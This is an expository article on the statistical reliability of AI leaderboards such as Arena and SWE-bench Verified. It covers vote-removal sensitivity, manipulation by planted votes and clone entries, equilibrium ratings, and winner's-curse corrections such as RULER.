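Confidence intervals describe how much a ranking would vary if Arena collected a new random set of votes. Another test looks for the smallest number of existing votes whose removal changes the order. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, ran this test on several sets of votes, including 57,477 human votes from Arena. Checking every subset would take far too long, so they used a formula to estimate how much each vote affects the gap between two models. They removed the votes that did most to keep the current order, then refitted the ratings to confirm that the order had changed.

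Removing two votes, or 0.00348% of the total, moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4. In both votes, it had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets affect a rating more than ordinary losses because a vote's effect is proportional to the difference between the actual and predicted results. Losing a battle that a model had a 95% chance of winning has almost twice the effect of losing an even one.

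Random removal had much less effect. Huang and colleagues deleted 1% of the votes at random, about 575, and repeated this 100 times. The top model kept its place in 77 runs. When they deleted 0.1%, it kept its place in 97% of runs. On the eight other sets they tested, random 1% deletions never changed the leader.

The two tests differ because a lead can be statistically solid and still rest on a small share of the votes. Suppose A and B have met a million times and A has won 502,000 battles. A's win rate is 50.2%, with a 95% interval from 50.1% to 50.3%, so its lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Deleting 4,001 votes at random takes about 2,000 from each model and leaves A almost 4,000 ahead. Deleting 4,001 of A's wins, only 0.4% of the votes, puts B ahead. Collecting more votes narrows the interval but does not raise this percentage, which depends on the size of the gap, here only 1.4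 rating points.

The two-vote result is therefore less alarming than it sounds, because it shows that two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied, which their intervals would also have shown. A Bradley–Terry ranking of professional basketball teams has the same weakness, since removing 17 of 109,892 games changes the top team. Huang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and repeated the test with Arena's older interval-based ranks, where models can share first place. Removing 29 votes, or 0.05%, changed which models shared it. But they counted any model joining or leaving that group as a change, and a model just outside the cut-off needs only a small change in its score to join.

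The ranking on MT-Bench, which used expert judges and 80 carefully written questions, was much more stable in their tests. They had to remove 92 of its 3,355 human votes (2.74%) to change the leader. They suggest that the experts and the questions probably explain this, but MT-Bench also compares only six models, and a wide gap at the top would have the same effect. They advise arenas, among other things, to ask voters how confident they are and to filter out prompts that don't help distinguish good models. Both steps would help only if they widen the gaps between models relative to the noise.

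Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the test in May 2026 to adding and reversing votes. On the same Arena dataset, they changed the top model by removing five votes, reversing three or adding nine, though Huang and colleagues had needed to remove only two. Both groups used approximate searches, so fewer changes might be enough. Reversing a vote takes a win from one model and gives it to the other, so it usually requires fewer changes than removal. In all their tests, random changes barely changed the ranking.

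In one case of their test of added votes, they chose only which models would meet. The higher-rated model won every added battle, as the existing ratings predicted, but nine battles were enough to change the leader. An operator that decides which models meet can therefore change the leader in a near tie without any dishonest votes.

A harder target required the lower-ranked of two neighbouring models to overtake the other and end up with an interval entirely above the other's. Meeting this target took about 13 times as many changes on average, but it was still possible in several datasets before the limit of 5% of votes.

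### Why this makes manipulation a concern

Outsiders can't delete or reverse other people's votes on Arena, but anyone can add votes. Someone trying to help a model won't vote at random, so a ranking that is stable under random deletions may still be easy to manipulate. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which a few hundred planted votes, among about 1.7 million, significantly changed the top rankings. They also cite work that found voters can often tell which model wrote an anonymous answer, so hiding the names protects less. Some people have a reason to manipulate the rankings because millions of dollars are bet on them and companies use them in marketing.

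New models are the most exposed to manipulation because they have few votes, so each extra vote moves their ratings further. Arenas can make manipulation harder by requiring accounts, limiting how often each person votes and looking for suspicious patterns. Arena already filters out some votes. Careless votes are harder to filter out because each one looks ordinary. In one experiment, researchers replaced 10% of votes with random ones, and two models moved by up to five places.

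Confidence intervals don't account for planted votes, because the formulas assume every vote is honest. Readers who pay attention to the intervals are still harder to fool. A few well-chosen votes can swap two nearly tied models, but in the May 2026 tests, producing a lead that the intervals confirmed took about 13 times as many vote changes as a swap. A reader who already treated the two models as tied would have no reason to react to the swap.

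## What a new entrant does to the other ratings

A model that has just joined an arena has few votes, so its rating has a wide margin of error. Its battles can also move the ratings of existing models. How far those ratings move depends on how well the Bradley–Terry model describes the votes and on whether the new model resembles one already on the leaderboard.

### Why vote counts differ

Claude Opus 4.6 joined the text board on 6 February 2026, according to Arena's changelog, and had 84,188 votes by 22 November, or roughly 290 a day. At that pace, a new model would reach the 1,000-vote minimum in three or four days but would need more than nine months to match Opus 4.6's margin of error.

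A new model's rating becomes precise sooner if the model gets extra battles. By the 681 / √n rule, another 1,000 votes narrow the margin of a model with 1,000 votes from about ±22 to ±15, but they would narrow Opus 4.6's margin by little more than a hundredth of a point. An operator who wants precise ratings therefore has good reason to favour newcomers when choosing which models meet. Arena's policy leaves room for this by allowing exceptions to equal sampling. It reserves at least 20% of battles for pairs of public models, so unreleased models can take part in as many as 80%.

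Sampling can also work against a newcomer. In 2024, the developers of Aya Expanse, an open-weight model, noticed that Arena seemed to be showing it much less often than proprietary models, according to their account quoted on Simon Willison's weblog. A model that is shown less often keeps a wide margin of error for longer.

Once Arena retires a model, the model stops collecting votes, so an older version's rating can permanently keep a wide margin of error. In LMArena's sample fit to votes released in July 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a margin of ±6.5 points, while its March preview has ±16. The preview's variance is about six times as large, which suggests that it had about a sixth as many votes.

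### Weighting rare pairings

When the Bradley–Terry model is only roughly right, unequal vote counts affect the values the ratings converge to, as well as their precision. If the model were exactly right, the counts would affect only precision.

Suppose models A and B each win half of their battles against each other, A beats C 80% of the time, and B beats C 60% of the time. No three ratings fit all of these results, because the battles against C imply that A should beat B about 73% of the time. With equal votes for each pair, the best compromise puts A about 49 points above B. If A and C had met only a tenth as often as the other pairs, A's strong record against C would count for less, and the gap would be about 12 points even though the models were the same.

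Since 23 July 2025, Arena has weighted battles inversely to how often they appear. Read literally, this means that if A and C have a tenth as many votes as the other pairs, each of their votes counts ten times as much, and the gap returns to 49 points. Arena also states in its policy that the scores stay unbiased whatever sampling rates it sets. That is reasonable for pairs that have met often enough, but weights can't supply results for pairs that have never met. The weights also don't adjust for which models are listed, which matters when some entries are copies of others.

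Weighting makes the ratings noisier. Suppose a model has 900 battles against one well-measured opponent and 100 against another, and the operator wants both opponents to count equally. The 100 battles then carry half the weight. The number of equally weighted battles that would give the same precision is

effective number = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

With weights of 1/900 and 1/100, the model's 1,000 battles give only as much precision as 360 evenly weighted ones, so its margin of error grows from about ±22 to ±36.

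LMArena reported wider intervals after the change and expected more ties, especially on boards with few votes per model, such as the one for questions about images. In November 2025 it switched to raw ranks without ties, so the extra width now appears only in the margins and rank spreads.

The case for weighting depends on how far the rating model is from the truth. If the rating model held exactly, any set of weights would lead to the same ratings in the long run, and unequal weights would only add noise. The unweighted fit already corrects for much of the imbalance because it accounts for the strength of each model's opponents. *Ranking and Selection from Pairwise Comparisons* (2021), which covers rating methods for citation data, argues that simple average win rates perform well only if the schedule is balanced, and that the Bradley–Terry fit is more robust.

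### Why retired models stay in the fit

On 5 August 2025, Arena began including battles against unlisted models, such as retired ones, in the vote totals it displays. The ratings did not change, because Arena was already using those battles to calculate them.

A retired model's battles still help to compare the models it was paired with. Suppose A beat a retired model 70% of the time and B beat it 60% of the time. These results imply that A would beat B in about 61% of battles, a rating gap of 77 points, even if the two have never been compared directly. Deleting the retired model's battles would remove that evidence. Models that have been on the site for years would lose the most evidence, since many of their past opponents are retired.

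A retired model gets no new votes. Its existing votes reflect an earlier crowd's preferences on an earlier mix of prompts, so if tastes have changed since then, the comparison is out of date. Weighting could make this worse, because a small number of old battles against a retired model can count as much as a large number of recent ones against a current model. Discounting old votes would reduce the problem but widen the margins of error.

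### When a newcomer changes the gap between two others

If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, adding a new model, D, should not change the gaps between the existing models' ratings in the long run. D's chance of beating each existing model depends only on the gap between their strengths, so the old strengths still fit the data best. Individual ratings will fluctuate within their margins of error as votes come in. D's battles make the other ratings more precise, because they give existing models such as A and B a shared opponent.

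When the model is only approximate, the ratings are a compromise among all the results, so adding D's results can shift the gap between A and B even if neither has changed. The extreme case is a clone, an entry that behaves the same, or nearly the same, as one already on the list. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) studies the same kind of fit in chatbot training, where developers use people's choices between answers to learn which answers to reward. The paper analyses a fit with a penalty on large ratings and proves that, when every pair counts equally, it matches each entry's average win rate against all the others, apart from a correction for the penalty. Each entry therefore counts equally in the others' averages, and adding a clone makes one model count twice.

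In the example above, suppose C's developer lists more copies of C, and every pair again has the same number of votes.

| Entries identical to C (including C) | A's lead over B (points) | Predicted share of battles A wins against B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 57% |
| 2 | 76 | 61% |
| 5 | 114 | 66% |
| Unlimited | 170 | 73% |

A and B still tie whenever they meet, and no model has improved. With five identical entries, A's lead has more than doubled because the results against C now outweigh the direct battles between A and B.

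Clones can also reverse the order of two other models. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time and C 70% of the time, while B beats C 75% of the time. If a leaderboard ranks models by the sum of their win rates, A leads B by 1.25 to 1.20 when there is one C. With three copies of C, B leads A by 2.70 to 2.65.

Weighting pairs equally does not prevent this and can cause it. If Arena split C's existing votes among five identical entries, an unweighted fit would still put A 49 points ahead. A fit that gave every pair the same weight would treat each copy as a full opponent and put A 114 points ahead.

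The effect is much smaller on a large board. Suppose 400 other models are level with A and B and beat C 70% of the time. Adding one C puts A about 0.3 points above B, and adding five copies of C puts A about 1.7 points above. Bakshi and colleagues also found that real votes break the rules less than this example does, at least between unrelated models. On Arena's full text board, a few clones would probably shift other models by a point or two at most. That could still swap two neighbours near the top, and the shifts could be much larger on a board with 20 models.

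### Ratings that ignore copies

In voting theory, a method is independent of clones if adding a copy of a candidate does not change the result. Procaccia and colleagues proved that the standard penalised fit lacks even an approximate version of this property. To remedy this, they weight each entry by how unusual it is. They place the entries in a space where similar ones are close together, and an entry's weight is the share of the space nearer to it than to any other entry. A new clone takes most of its weight from the entry it copies and little from the rest. In the example, if the five identical entries shared C's original weight, A's lead would return to 49 points.

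The researchers tested the idea on answers to the request "Describe Paris". An AI model wrote the answers and simulated three types of voter, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. After the researchers added near-copies to the data, the top topic under the standard fit changed from romance to art, while scores from the weighted fit stayed roughly the same. They designed the test to show this failure, and they say it does not indicate how common near-copies are in practice.

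Two related methods from Google DeepMind ignore repeated prompts as well as repeated models. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, treat evaluation as a three-player game. One player picks a prompt and scores points when the two models' answers differ clearly in quality. The "king" picks a model and tries to win on that prompt. The "rebel" picks a model to beat the king's, with a penalty for picking the same one. An equilibrium is a set of choices, usually with probabilities attached, from which no player can gain by switching alone. A model's rating is the amount the king would gain or lose by switching from its equilibrium choice to that model.

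A copy of a model or prompt gives a player no new option, so it should not affect the equilibrium. But a game can have many equilibria, and the usual rule for choosing one is sensitive to copies because it favours spreading the probabilities evenly. With two distinct options and three extra copies of the second, an even spread puts 80% of the probability on the second option and its copies. Liu, Gemp and colleagues replaced this rule with one that measures how similarly two options perform and treats identical ones as a single option.

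The researchers applied the method to 17 models and 500 prompts chosen to separate strong models. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the answers and came first under the equilibrium ratings. The ranking was close to the Elo ranking, with a few models moving a place or two. The researchers then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. With 250 copies, it had fallen well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first under the equilibrium ratings even with 500. The researchers acknowledge that Gemini 1.5 Pro may have favoured its own answers, so its first place is weak evidence that it was the best model. Its stable position is better evidence that the equilibrium ratings resist the effect of duplicated prompts, because both methods used the same judgements.

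The guarantee covers only exact copies. To test near-copies, the researchers added random changes of up to 0.01, on a scale from −1 to 1, to the results for the repeated prompts. The equilibrium rankings changed gradually, even with 1,000 added prompts, while the Elo rankings were skewed much as before.

They also simulated what happens when each new model must take first place to enter. Over 32 runs, models that competed on Elo improved mainly at the skill that the starting prompts happened to over-represent, while models that competed on equilibrium ratings improved at a wider range of skills. The simulation simplifies AI development, but it suggests that a rating rule can influence which models appear next as well as how existing ones rank.

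*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of choosing an equilibrium. It uses a looser kind of equilibrium, in which a referee draws combinations of a prompt and two models with fixed probabilities. The probabilities form an equilibrium if no player would do better on average by ignoring the referee and always making the same choice. A model's deviation rating is the average gain from always choosing it, which is never above zero. The method finds the probabilities that make the largest gain as small as possible, fixes the ratings that reach this limit, and repeats the process for the rest.

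The gains are unique, though several sets of probabilities may give them. Copying a model only repeats a condition already in the calculation, so the ratings cannot change. Standard software can do each step.

Both methods have practical limits. Judging every pair of 17 models eight times on 500 prompts takes 544,000 judgements, which is why Liu, Gemp and colleagues used an AI judge. They say their method can handle tens of models on ordinary hardware but would be hard to scale further, and Arena lists more than 400. Marris and colleagues used LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks, instead of Arena's votes because their method needs a result for every model and each Arena prompt compares only two. Four models tied for first, one each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each was strong at something different, such as coding or summarising.

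The four-way tie occurs because an equilibrium rating measures something different from an average. An arena rating estimates how often voters will prefer a model on the prompts they submit, while an equilibrium rating measures how well the model holds up against the strongest alternatives on the prompts that separate them. Marris and colleagues show how much the two approaches can differ with results from Atari video games. A human player ranks 18th, third from last, on average scores but 7th on their ratings for the three-player game, because people do relatively well at games that are hard for the AI systems.

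A buyer may well prefer the average. If 40% of users ask for help with code, the repeated coding prompts are evidence of demand, and ignoring them would make the ranking less useful to those users. Liu, Gemp and colleagues accept that discounting repeated votes goes against the spirit of voting theory, but they argue that open sites need protection because anyone can submit the same prompt many times. Equilibrium ratings are also harder to explain, because a gap between two of them can't be converted into a win rate the way a gap between Arena ratings can.

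For a site like Arena, which already removes heavily repeated prompts, it seems better to discount duplicate models but still count prompts as often as people submit them. Companies then couldn't gain influence by listing near-copies, and the rating would still describe what users want.

### One model in several rows

Near-clones are common on current leaderboards, mainly because developers sell models with adjustable effort, a setting for how long a model reasons before answering. On 27 July 2026 Arena added Claude Opus 5 to its text board twice, at "high" and "max" effort. On its coding board, GPT-5.6 Sol at "xhigh" effort appears once on its own and once in Codex, OpenAI's agent software, with the label "harness". In September 2025 Arena listed the image model Seedream 4 separately for each hosting service, because the same model can behave differently on different platforms.

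Each new entry pushes every model ranked below it down a place, even if no rating changes. On a view of Arena's text board that leaves out ties, six Anthropic entries held fourth to ninth place, and a cheaper Google model was tenth. Three companies had models ahead of it (Meta, Anthropic and Google itself), so its rank makes the field look more crowded than it is.

Extra rows also take up battles. If 100 models are active and Arena samples them equally, a model with five versions appears in about five times as many battles as a rival with one. Some of those battles are between two versions of the same model, and many of these end in ties. Arena removes the rare battles in which a model is matched against itself because two services were supplying it at once, but it counts two effort levels as different models and keeps their battles.

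A company's flagship model may get a higher rating when weaker models from the same family are on the leaderboard. When Liu, Gemp and colleagues traced the sources of their ratings, each of the three top models gained most from comparisons with its own family. They suggest that developers may choose which models to release partly by how well those models do against earlier or smaller versions. Bakshi and colleagues give a similar example, in which Llama 3 70B beat a smaller model from its family more often than results against shared opponents implied. Under an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, each additional family member that the flagship beats more often than expected would raise the flagship's rating slightly.

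### Grouping entries by family

The simplest remedy is to give each model one rank and show its versions underneath. Epoch AI's index data already allows this because it records the version tested, such as "Claude Opus 4.6 (max)", separately from its model. Each version still needs its own score, since higher effort usually costs more and a buyer may want to know whether it is worth the price.

When a leaderboard groups several versions of a model, its operators have to decide which score represents the group. Using the highest score favours companies that list many versions, because each version is another chance of a lucky result. An average would penalise a company for offering a cheap, low-effort setting. Asking the developer to name a default version before voting starts avoids both problems, though the developer may choose a version that few customers can afford.

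Grouping rows makes the ranking easier to read but doesn't change the ratings. To limit the influence of clones on other models, the operator would also have to share one model's weight among its versions when fitting the ratings, which requires a rule for what counts as a version. Liu, Gemp and colleagues grouped models by the start of their names. That is enough for an analysis, but a developer could evade the rule by renaming a model. A rule based on how similarly two entries perform would be harder to evade, but it would need many votes, because two unrelated models can look alike by chance when both have wide margins of error.

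The software that runs a model, called a harness, is a separate problem because one harness may run several models. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) describes a way to rate models, tools and agent frameworks jointly. An entry's strength can then be the sum of a rating for the model and a rating for its software, so a new combination adds evidence about both. This works best when several models run in several harnesses. If only OpenAI's models run in Codex, we can use the votes to estimate how much Codex helps those models, but not how much it would help Claude. Adding the two ratings also assumes that a harness helps every model equally, which is doubtful when a company has built its software around its own models.

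## Why the top score is usually too high

Luck often helps a model to first place, so the top score tends to overstate how good the leader is. This effect's name, the winner's curse, comes from oil lease auctions, where the company that most overestimated the oil tended to win. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in any decision where someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate.

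The winner's curse occurs even when no one cheats and the test has no faults. If an operator scored one model on many fresh sets of tasks, the scores that were too high would balance those that were too low. But a model with a lucky error is more likely to rank first, so the top score tends to be too high. A private test that no developer has seen has the same problem, because its scores also contain sampling error.

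### How far above the truth

Suppose k models are equally good, and the errors in their scores are independent and roughly normal with standard error s. Each score is then the shared true score plus s times a random draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The top score is the true score plus s times the largest of the k draws, so on average

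overstatement = s × M(k)

where M(k) is the expected maximum of k standard normal draws.

For two models, M(k) needs only a short calculation. The larger of two draws equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average is zero in the long run. The gap has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, and a normal variable's typical size, ignoring its sign, is 0.80 standard deviations. The gap is therefore 1.13 on average, and half of it is 0.56. For more models, *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general formula, which for the maximum is

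M(k) = k ∫ x Φ(x)^(k−1) φ(x) dx

Here φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw falls below x, so Φ(x)^(k−1) is the chance that the other k−1 draws all do. A table from the University of Washington lists the values for up to 39 draws. For more draws, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024) give the approximation (0.2069 ln(ln k) + 0.942)⁴ in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*.

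| Equally good models | M(k) | Average overstatement if s = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.6 |
| 173 | 2.69 | 4.9 |

A score of 79% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points. The top score's overstatement grows more slowly as more models are added, so going from 10 models to 173 raises it by only 75%.

Repeated runs of the same agent provide a check on the formula, because they are in effect equally good entries. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of several coding agents ten times on SWE-bench Verified with identical settings. The model Qwen3-32B in one agent program averaged 23.9% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so the formula predicts that the best of ten runs will be about 2.2 points above the average. The best run scored 26.4%, which is 2.5 points above.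 For DeepSWE-preview, a version of the same model trained for coding, the formula predicts a gap of 1.5 points, and the actual gap was 1.0.

Scores at lower ranks are also biased. Among ten equally good models, the second-highest score is too high by 1.00 standard errors on average, and the lowest is too low by 1.54. Xu and colleagues call this rank-induced bias.

### Shared errors and real differences

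Models on a task-based leaderboard face the same tasks, so an easy set raises all their scores together. If the errors have correlation r, each one can be split into a part that all the models share and a part of the model's own, with variance (1 − r)s². The shared part can't help any model reach the top, and it averages out to zero. Only the models' own parts count, so

overstatement = s × √(1 − r) × M(k)

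With a correlation of 0.5, ten models and s = 1.8, the overstatement falls from 2.8 points to 2.0.

The correlation is higher on SWE-bench Verified. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared published results task by task. The two leading entries each solved 396 tasks. They both solved 378 of the same tasks and both failed 86, so they disagreed on only 36, which gives a correlation of about 0.78. In a typical pair among the 16 entries that solved at least 370 tasks, the stronger entry also solved 93.5% of the tasks the weaker one solved, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.7. If ten equally good entries had errors this similar, the top score would be about 1.3 to 1.5 points too high.

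Real differences between models reduce the overstatement further, because a model that is clearly better doesn't need luck to win. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options. When all three were equally good, the winner's estimate was too high by 0.85 standard errors. When their true values were one standard error apart, the overstatement was 0.54 standard errors, and at three standard errors apart it was 0.07. The 0.54 comes from their 2007 correction, because a simulation error in the original paper had put it at 0.22. The overstatement is largest where many models are close together near the top.

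An arena's ratings have the same problem, and some models have far more votes than others. Suppose two models are equally good but have margins of ±10 and ±5 points, as the top two on Arena's text board did in November 2026. If their errors are independent, each will lead half the time. The leader's rating will be too high by an average of 3.6 points when it is the model with the wider margin, and 0.9 points when it is the other. A new model in first place therefore deserves more doubt than an old one with the same lead, because it usually has fewer votes and a wider margin.

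### How RULER estimates the overstatement

The formula can't be applied directly because the true scores and their spacing are unknown. Xu and colleagues instead estimate the overstatement from the leaderboard's own results, using a method they call RULER (Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report). It starts from a table with one row per task and one column per model. A computer draws m rows at random, allowing repeats, ranks the models on those rows alone, and repeats the process 5,000 times. It keeps each row whole, so a task that is hard for most models is still hard for most models whenever it is drawn. For a benchmark with N tasks, m is N to the power 0.9, rounded down, which is 268 for SWE-bench Verified.

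In each resample, the full set of tasks stands in for the truth. The model that comes first has usually done better on the drawn tasks than on the full set, and the difference measures how much luck helped it. The adjustment for a given rank is

adjustment = √(m/N) × average of (resample score − full score)

where the average covers whichever model held that rank in each resample. The square root corrects for the extra noise in a smaller set of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a resample's winner scored about 1.5 points more there than on all 500 tasks. Multiplying by √(268/500), or 0.73, gives 1.12 points for first place. The adjustment belongs to the rank and not to the model. Because two entries tied for the lead, each received the average of the adjustments for first and second place, which was 0.90.

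An ordinary bootstrap, which draws as many tasks as the original set has, underestimates the winner's curse when models are tied. As with rank intervals, its resamples tend to keep the luckier model in front, so it counts some of that luck as ability. Drawing fewer tasks makes the new noise larger than the lucky gap, so first place varies among the tied models, as it should. In theory, this works because the number of tasks drawn, m, becomes a tiny fraction of the benchmark size, N, as the benchmark grows. Drawing 268 of 500 tasks makes the noise only 1.4 times as large as in a full-size resample, so it only partly corrects the underestimate.

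The same resamples produce a rank probability matrix, which shows how often each model took each rank. The two leaders on SWE-bench Verified came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of resamples, and the third-placed entry in 26.4%. The 80% rank interval, which leaves out the best 10% and worst 10% of a model's ranks, ran from 1 to 6 for both leaders.

RULER then groups models into tiers by going down the list and adding each model to the current tier if all the tier's intervals, including the new one, share at least one rank. Otherwise it starts a new tier. Requiring a common rank prevents a chain of small overlaps from putting the first and fiftieth models in the same tier. On SWE-bench Verified, 13 of 173 entries share the first tier, and all their intervals include rank 6.

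### What it found

The adjustment lowers the leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3% and third place's from 78.8% to 78.2%, shrinking the gap from 0.4 points to 0.1. Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks, including Tau2-Bench, a customer-service test, and WildBench, which is built from real users' requests.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Adjustment to the top score (points) | Models in the first tier |
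|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 3.86 | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench airline | 50 | 7 | 3.07 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 1.50 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 0.90 | 13 |
| Tau2-Bench telecom | 114 | 7 | 0.18 | 1 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 0.09 | 2 |

The adjustment was more than one point on 7 of the 14 benchmarks, and 12 of the 14 had more than one model in the first tier. Small tests had the largest adjustments. The telecom test is also fairly small, but its leader scored 98.25%, well ahead of the other models, so luck had little effect on its rank.

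In 2025 the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times. The median rise was 0.8 points, and 7 of the 13 were smaller than the leaders' 0.9-point adjustment. Xu and colleagues advise developers to claim a record only if their lead is larger than the estimated inflation. This test is loose because the old record was probably inflated too. Comparing the two entries task by task is a better and stricter test. The current leaders disagree on 36 tasks, so one would have to solve about 12 more than the other, a lead of 2.4 points, before chance became an unlikely explanation. Liu, Liu and colleagues ran such tests on the top thirty entries and could not distinguish the entries in any of the 29 neighbouring pairs.

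### Does the correction work?

Xu and colleagues checked the correction by splitting each benchmark's tasks in half at random. They ranked the models on one half, applied the correction, and rescored the same models on the other half, where luck on the first half could not raise their scores. Over 200 splits of each benchmark, the correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73. Half-size tests are noisier, so both errors are larger than they would be on a full benchmark.

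They also simulated 100 leaderboards modelled on SWE-bench Verified, with known true scores for every model. On average, the winner's score was too high by 1.41 points before the correction and 0.21 after it. The ordinary bootstrap left an average overstatement of 0.46 points. The correction reduced the typical error in the winner's score (the root mean squared error) only from 1.97 points to 1.55. It therefore removes most of the systematic overstatement but leaves an individual score almost as uncertain as before.

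One alternative is to estimate the overstatement directly from random half-splits and rescale it to the full test. In the simulation this left only 0.06 points of bias, but the adjustments varied more, so the typical error was slightly larger, at 1.64. Another alternative is shrinkage, which pulls every score towards the average of the field. The version Xu and colleagues tried left 1.10 points of bias, probably because the field included many weak models and the method treated most of the spread in scores as real differences.

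The winner's confidence interval needs correcting too. With ten equally good models and independent errors, an ordinary 95% interval around the top score contains the winner's true score only about 78% of the time (0.975 to the power 10). *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) gives intervals for several top-ranked candidates at once, meant to hold for the particular candidates selected as winners. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, propose a "zoom correction" that adapts to the amount of selection and allows any pattern of correlation between candidates, which suits models tested on the same tasks. A method described in *Valuing Winners* (2026) combines an interval calculated for the winning candidate with a wider one that is valid for every candidate, so that the resulting interval can't become too long.

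### Where the assumptions give way

RULER treats tasks as independent draws, but SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from 12 projects. Xu and colleagues repeated the standard analysis with the mix of projects held nearly fixed, and then with all the tasks from a project varying together. The adjustment for first place hardly changed across the three analyses, at 1.12, 1.20 and 1.16 points, but the first tier shrank from 13 entries to 12 and then to 4. Part of that last drop may come from the method, since the whole-project version uses noise of the full-sample size and the standard version uses more. On the telecom test, grouping the tasks into three types of issue raised the adjustment from 0.18 points to 1.05, though three groups are too few for a reliable figure.

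The number of entries in the first tier also depends on the rule. It grows from 13 to 24 with 95% rank intervals instead of 80%. Liu, Liu and colleagues grouped the top thirty by comparing each entry with its group's leader. They found 8 in the first group, or 19 after allowing for the number of tests. We can safely say that several entries share the lead on SWE-bench Verified, but not how many.

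The adjustment also assumes that the leaderboard lists every model tested. If a developer tries several versions in private and lists only the best, the adjustment is too small. New public entries can also lower a leader's adjusted score. When a third equally good model joins two leaders, M(k) rises from 0.56 to 0.85, so the adjustment for first place grows by half. A leader that kept its place would lose adjusted points even though neither the model nor its results had changed. Xu and colleagues want operators to publish the adjustment next to the raw score, which would at least let readers see what caused the drop.

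The mathematical guarantee assumes that models within a tier are exactly equal and that clear gaps separate the tiers. Real models are rarely exactly equal, but the correction also seems to work for near ties. In a simulation with two models that solve 50.0% and 50.5% of tasks, the worse one won 43% of the time on 500 tasks, and the correction cut the overstatement from 1.23 points to 0.22. With a gap of ten points, the true overstatement was under 0.01 points, but RULER subtracted about 0.18, so it slightly overcorrects the score of a clear leader.

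Smaller resamples blur real gaps between models, although they handle exact ties better. Drawing 12 tasks at a time instead of 268 raises the adjustment to the top SWE-bench Verified score from 1.12 to 1.91 points. Of the six settings Xu and colleagues tried, the default gave the smallest adjustment on all 14 benchmarks.

They also caution that RULER works from published results, so variation between runs must be assessed separately. Their figures already include some of this variation, because resampling treats a lucky pass on one task the same as an easy task. The figures don't include noise that affects many tasks at once, such as a server fault during a run.

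### How many tasks a benchmark needs

For models that are nearly tied, the overstatement shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, which gives a rule for planning a benchmark:

N ≥ (δ / ε)²

Here ε is the largest average overstatement the designer will accept, and δ is the current adjustment for first place times the square root of the current number of tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, δ is about 25.1. The benchmark would need 631 tasks to keep the average overstatement below 1 point, 2,522 to keep it below half a point, and 63,035 to keep it below a tenth of a point. These numbers apply if the new tasks resemble the old ones and the set of models stays the same.

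Ranking the entries correctly is harder than estimating the top score. The ten best entries all solved the same 285 tasks and failed the same 51, so only the other 164 distinguish them. Liu, Liu and colleagues estimate that separating a typical pair of neighbours in the top ten would take about 26,000 tasks of the same kind. Far fewer would be needed if the tasks divided the leaders more clearly. For example, if two entries had different results on 54 of every 500 tasks, and the better one solved 60% of those 54, about 900 tasks would be enough.

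Dropping the tasks that every leader passes or fails would spread out the scores, but it would also increase the overstatement. When Liu, Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty on the 209 tasks that divide the top twenty, the spread of scores grew from 8.8 points to 18.7, but they still could not separate any pair of neighbours. An adjustment of 1.12 points on 500 tasks is about 5.6 tasks, which would be 2.7 points on 209 tasks.

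## Testing many private versions and publishing one

RULER's correction works only if a leaderboard lists every model that took part. Arena's leaderboard doesn't list them all, because a developer can test several private variants there and publish only one.

### Luck, real gains and hidden failures

The top-scoring version's published rating is too high because some of its lead over the others is luck, though it may also be better than the rest. The other scores stay private, so outsiders can't tell how many versions were tested.

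Publishing only the highest-rated of many versions can inflate a rating through luck alone. A rating from 1,000 votes has a standard error of about 11 points. If 27 versions are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest rating among them will be 2.00 standard errors too high on average, or about 22 points. If a rival with a single entry is really 20 points better than all 27, the highest-rated version will still finish about 2 points ahead of it on average.

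Real versions differ in quality. Suppose their true ratings follow a bell curve with standard deviation t, and the standard error of each measured rating is s. With k versions, the average lead of the top score over the family's average then splits into

real gain = M(k) × t² / √(s² + t²)

luck = M(k) × s² / √(s² + t²)

where M(k) is again the expected maximum of k standard normal draws. For 27 versions with 1,000 votes each, the results are:

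| Real spread of the versions, t (points) | Top score's lead over the family average | Real gain | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| 15 | 37 | 24 | 13 |
| 30 | 64 | 56 | 8 |

When the versions differ more, a developer gains more from testing them, and a smaller share of that gain comes from luck. New votes will average out the luck and leave the real gain, though a real gain on Arena only means that its voters prefer the version.

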